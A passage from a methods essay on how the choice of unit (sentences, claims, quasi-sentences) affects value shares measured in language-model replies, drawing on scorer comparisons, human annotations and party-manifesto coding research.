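| DeBERTa to ValueLlama | Perceptions | 29.5% | 0.290 |
| DeBERTa on sentences to ValueLlama on perceptions | Neither | 31.3% | 0.311 |

The last row corresponds to comparing published GPV results with those of a sentence classifier. Changing the scorer alone produces about as much disagreement as this row shows, so it would be a mistake to attribute the disagreement to the unit.

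Part of the difference between the scorers is expected, because DeBERTa scores whether a value is present and ValueLlama scores whether the reply supports or opposes it. A reply that warns against controlling other people mentions power and opposes it, so DeBERTa should give power a positive score and ValueLlama a negative one. The choice between presence and direction can also reorder the values within ValueLlama's results. ValueLlama detected self-direction most often, in 28% of replies, but the replies supported it in some cases and opposed it in others, so it ranked only fifth by average signed score. Benevolence ranked first by that score, although ValueLlama detected it in only 16% of replies.

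ValueLlama also gave no score to 46.9% of replies. One configuration produced almost no usable text, but this accounts for only about three percentage points. DeBERTa returned scores for nearly all of the same perceptions, so the parser had usually found something and ValueLlama had classified it as irrelevant or without a clear direction. Chetvergov and colleagues looked at eight replies that ValueLlama had scored as zero and DeBERTa had scored strongly, and all eight contained an explicit value statement. They chose these replies because the scorers disagreed, so the result can't show how often ValueLlama misses a value, but it does show that researchers shouldn't report a zero as "no value".

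The same hand check included 32 other replies. One pattern was that DeBERTa coded replies differently by sentence than as a whole when they had several clauses about individual choice and harm to the environment. Values compete in these replies, so they would matter most to a study of trade-offs.

### What the human labels can settle

Chetvergov and colleagues also had three annotators label 200 of the written replies, 50 from each dataset. They marked each of the ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. A value counted as present if at least two annotators marked it as anything other than absent.

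The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.415 for presence and 0.403 for the four options. Their labels are a fairly weak standard for judging a scorer, but still better than comparing scorers only with one another.

| Method | Replies checked | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA on whole replies | 91 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeBERTa on GPV perceptions | 200 | 0.784 | 0.629 |
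| ValueLlama on GPV perceptions | 200 | 0.585 | 0.329 |

AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a value people marked as present than to one they marked as absent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

FULCRA came closest to the human majority. It had looked like the least useful method in the earlier comparison, because it found several active values in 95.7% of replies, 3.5 on average, and the top two were almost always tied. The annotators may also have seen several values in most replies. If so, FULCRA could be good at detecting which values are present but unable to identify the dominant one.

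The ranking has some weaknesses. FULCRA's scores were available for only 91 of the replies, so its figures describe a different and smaller set. The researchers picked the 200 replies from those with complete results from both GPV methods, which excludes any reply where the parser failed. ValueLlama is also at a disadvantage in a test of whether a value is present, because it is designed to detect support and opposition.

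The main limitation for the choice of unit is that nobody compared DeBERTa's sentence scores or whole-reply scores with the human labels, so we don't know which were right in the 17.8% of replies where they disagreed. The labels also record only whether a value is present in a whole reply, so even a complete comparison would show which method finds the right values but not which gives them the right shares. Testing shares would require people to judge how much of a reply each value takes up.

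The study's exploratory ranking of 17 configurations by how consistent their values are doesn't settle this either. The ranking hardly changes when the scoring method does (the correlations with the main version are between 0.966 and 0.988), but much of that stability comes from the data on ratings and choices, which are the same in every version and don't depend on how anyone divides a text.

### Party manifestos, where the unit matters little

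Political scientists had the same argument about units long before language models. The Comparative Manifestos Project divides party manifestos into "quasi-sentences", each a sentence or part of one that makes a single policy statement. The share of quasi-sentences in each policy category then describes what the party stands for. Cova (2023) explains that sentence length varies between party families, languages and countries, and that quasi-sentences are meant to capture the message regardless of style. The same reason could be given for dividing model replies into claims rather than sentences.

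People don't agree on where quasi-sentences begin and end. In *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012) therefore asked whether the extra effort of using them changes the result. If the measured political content is about the same either way, it makes sense to use ordinary sentences, which a program can identify consistently.

*Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study* (Benoit, Daubler and colleagues, 2011) gives the working rules for a study of 8,481 quasi-sentences. The Manifesto Project's coders had already marked these and assigned them to 57 categories, one of them for uncoded text. The researchers recorded each quasi-sentence's code, its word count and the ordinary sentence it belonged to, so they could compare the two units on the same texts and codes. They concluded that ordinary sentences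 are valid units.

The formula for the shift may explain why the unit mattered so little. One excerpt from a Liberal Democrat manifesto had 83 sentences and 112 quasi-sentences, an average of 1.35 per sentence. If no sentence contained more than two, sd(*k*)/mean(*k*) is about 0.35. For a category with 5% of the sentences and a weak correlation of 0.1 between the code and the number of quasi-sentences, the shift is 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.22 = 0.008, less than one percentage point. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, but a party has no obvious reason to put more statements into a sentence about defence than into one about schools.

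Two details of the procedure also make agreement more likely. If a coder had marked several ordinary sentences as one quasi-sentence, the researchers counted them as one sentence, so the sentences were never finer than the quasi-sentences. Coders also didn't always split sentences where they could have. Däubler and colleagues mention a sentence that calls for both "production sustainability" and "environmental sustainability", which the coder treated as one unit and coded only for the environment. A language model told to extract every claim would probably have returned two claims.

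Research on automatic coding points in the same direction. Nikolaev and Papay (2025), in *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, trained a model to divide manifestos from 41 countries into statements and label them in one go. They then calculated a left–right score for each manifesto:

score = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L* + *O*),

where *R*, *L* and *O* are the numbers of right-leaning, left-leaning and other statements. The score is the share of right-leaning statements minus the share of left-leaning ones.

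F1 for statements with exactly the right boundaries and label was 40.7 out of 100, and it rose to 48.6 when the researchers gave the model the correct boundaries. The left–right scores barely improved, with their correlation with scores from the human codes rising from 0.74 to 0.75. This is partly because mistaking one left-leaning category for another doesn't change the left–right score.

Labelling individual statements more accurately doesn't always make the totals more accurate. In Bulgarian manifestos, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 was much better than Llama 3.1 8B at finding and labelling statements, but its left–right scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.45, compared with 0.62 for Llama. Nikolaev and Papay conclude that the kind of error matters more for the total than the number of errors. Similarly, an extractor that makes a few errors, all of which undercount autonomy, can distort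 a comparison of values more than one that makes many random errors.

The choice of unit should matter little if most sentences yield one unit, if the number of units is unrelated to the value, and if the researcher only needs totals. Däubler and colleagues explicitly assume the last condition, that the aim of coding is an overall measure and differences between individual units are of no interest. A study of how one reply balances autonomy against safety doesn't meet that condition. Long texts aren't enough either, because they reduce only chance variation. A model that always lists three dangers and states the father's rights once will produce the same gap in every reply.

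Counting sentences is especially risky when model replies contain lists. Benoit and colleagues leave out headings and count each bullet point as a sentence. Under those rules, the list version of S3, with its three bullets and closing line, becomes four units. If all four are coded as safety, safety's share of the reply is 5/8 = 62.5%, the same as with claims. Formatting alone raises the share by 22.5 percentage points, and a researcher comparing a model that often uses bullets with one that writes paragraphs could mistake this for a difference in values.

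### Checks on a reported share

The units should be final before anyone codes them. A coder who can still split a passage into more units can unintentionally make a value look more important. Researchers should write down the rules for bullets, headings and semicolons, as Benoit and colleagues did, and give every coder the same list of units. If an extractor produces the list, they should also save it, because a second run may return a different one.

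Counting again with another unit shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of unit. Counting words takes the least work because it reuses the sentence codes. In the car-keys reply, it is enough to show that the tie between autonomy and safety depends on the unit. Extracting claims takes more work but also gives the average number of claims per sentence for each value, which is 1 for autonomy and 2.5 for safety in this reply. If the averages are similar across values, the claim shares will be close to the sentence shares. The same coder has to do both counts, or the comparison will mix the effect of the unit with the effect of the coder, as the *STONIC* results show. If the two counts rank the values differently, the researcher should report both and avoid saying which value dominates.

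The researcher should also remove the extractor's duplicates before calculating shares, which is straightforward if each claim carries the number of its source sentence.

Even without duplicates, claims from the same sentence shouldn't count as independent evidence. If a coder decides that S3 is merely a medical fact, all three of its claims change together, so the safety share falls from 62.5% to 25% by claim, compared with 40% to 20% by sentence. Treating the eight claims as separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is. For a margin of error, it is safer to resample whole replies, or whole situations if several models answered the same ones, as Chetvergov and colleagues did.

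Finally, a study that reports shares should also report how much text received no value code. The number of uncoded units lets a reader recalculate the shares with or without them. Text that never became a unit has to be reported separately, because a count of units leaves it out. When the units are filtered claims, 18 of the 52 words in the car-keys reply belong to no unit. Reporting this would warn readers that the 0% for autonomy may be due to the filter rather than the reply's content.
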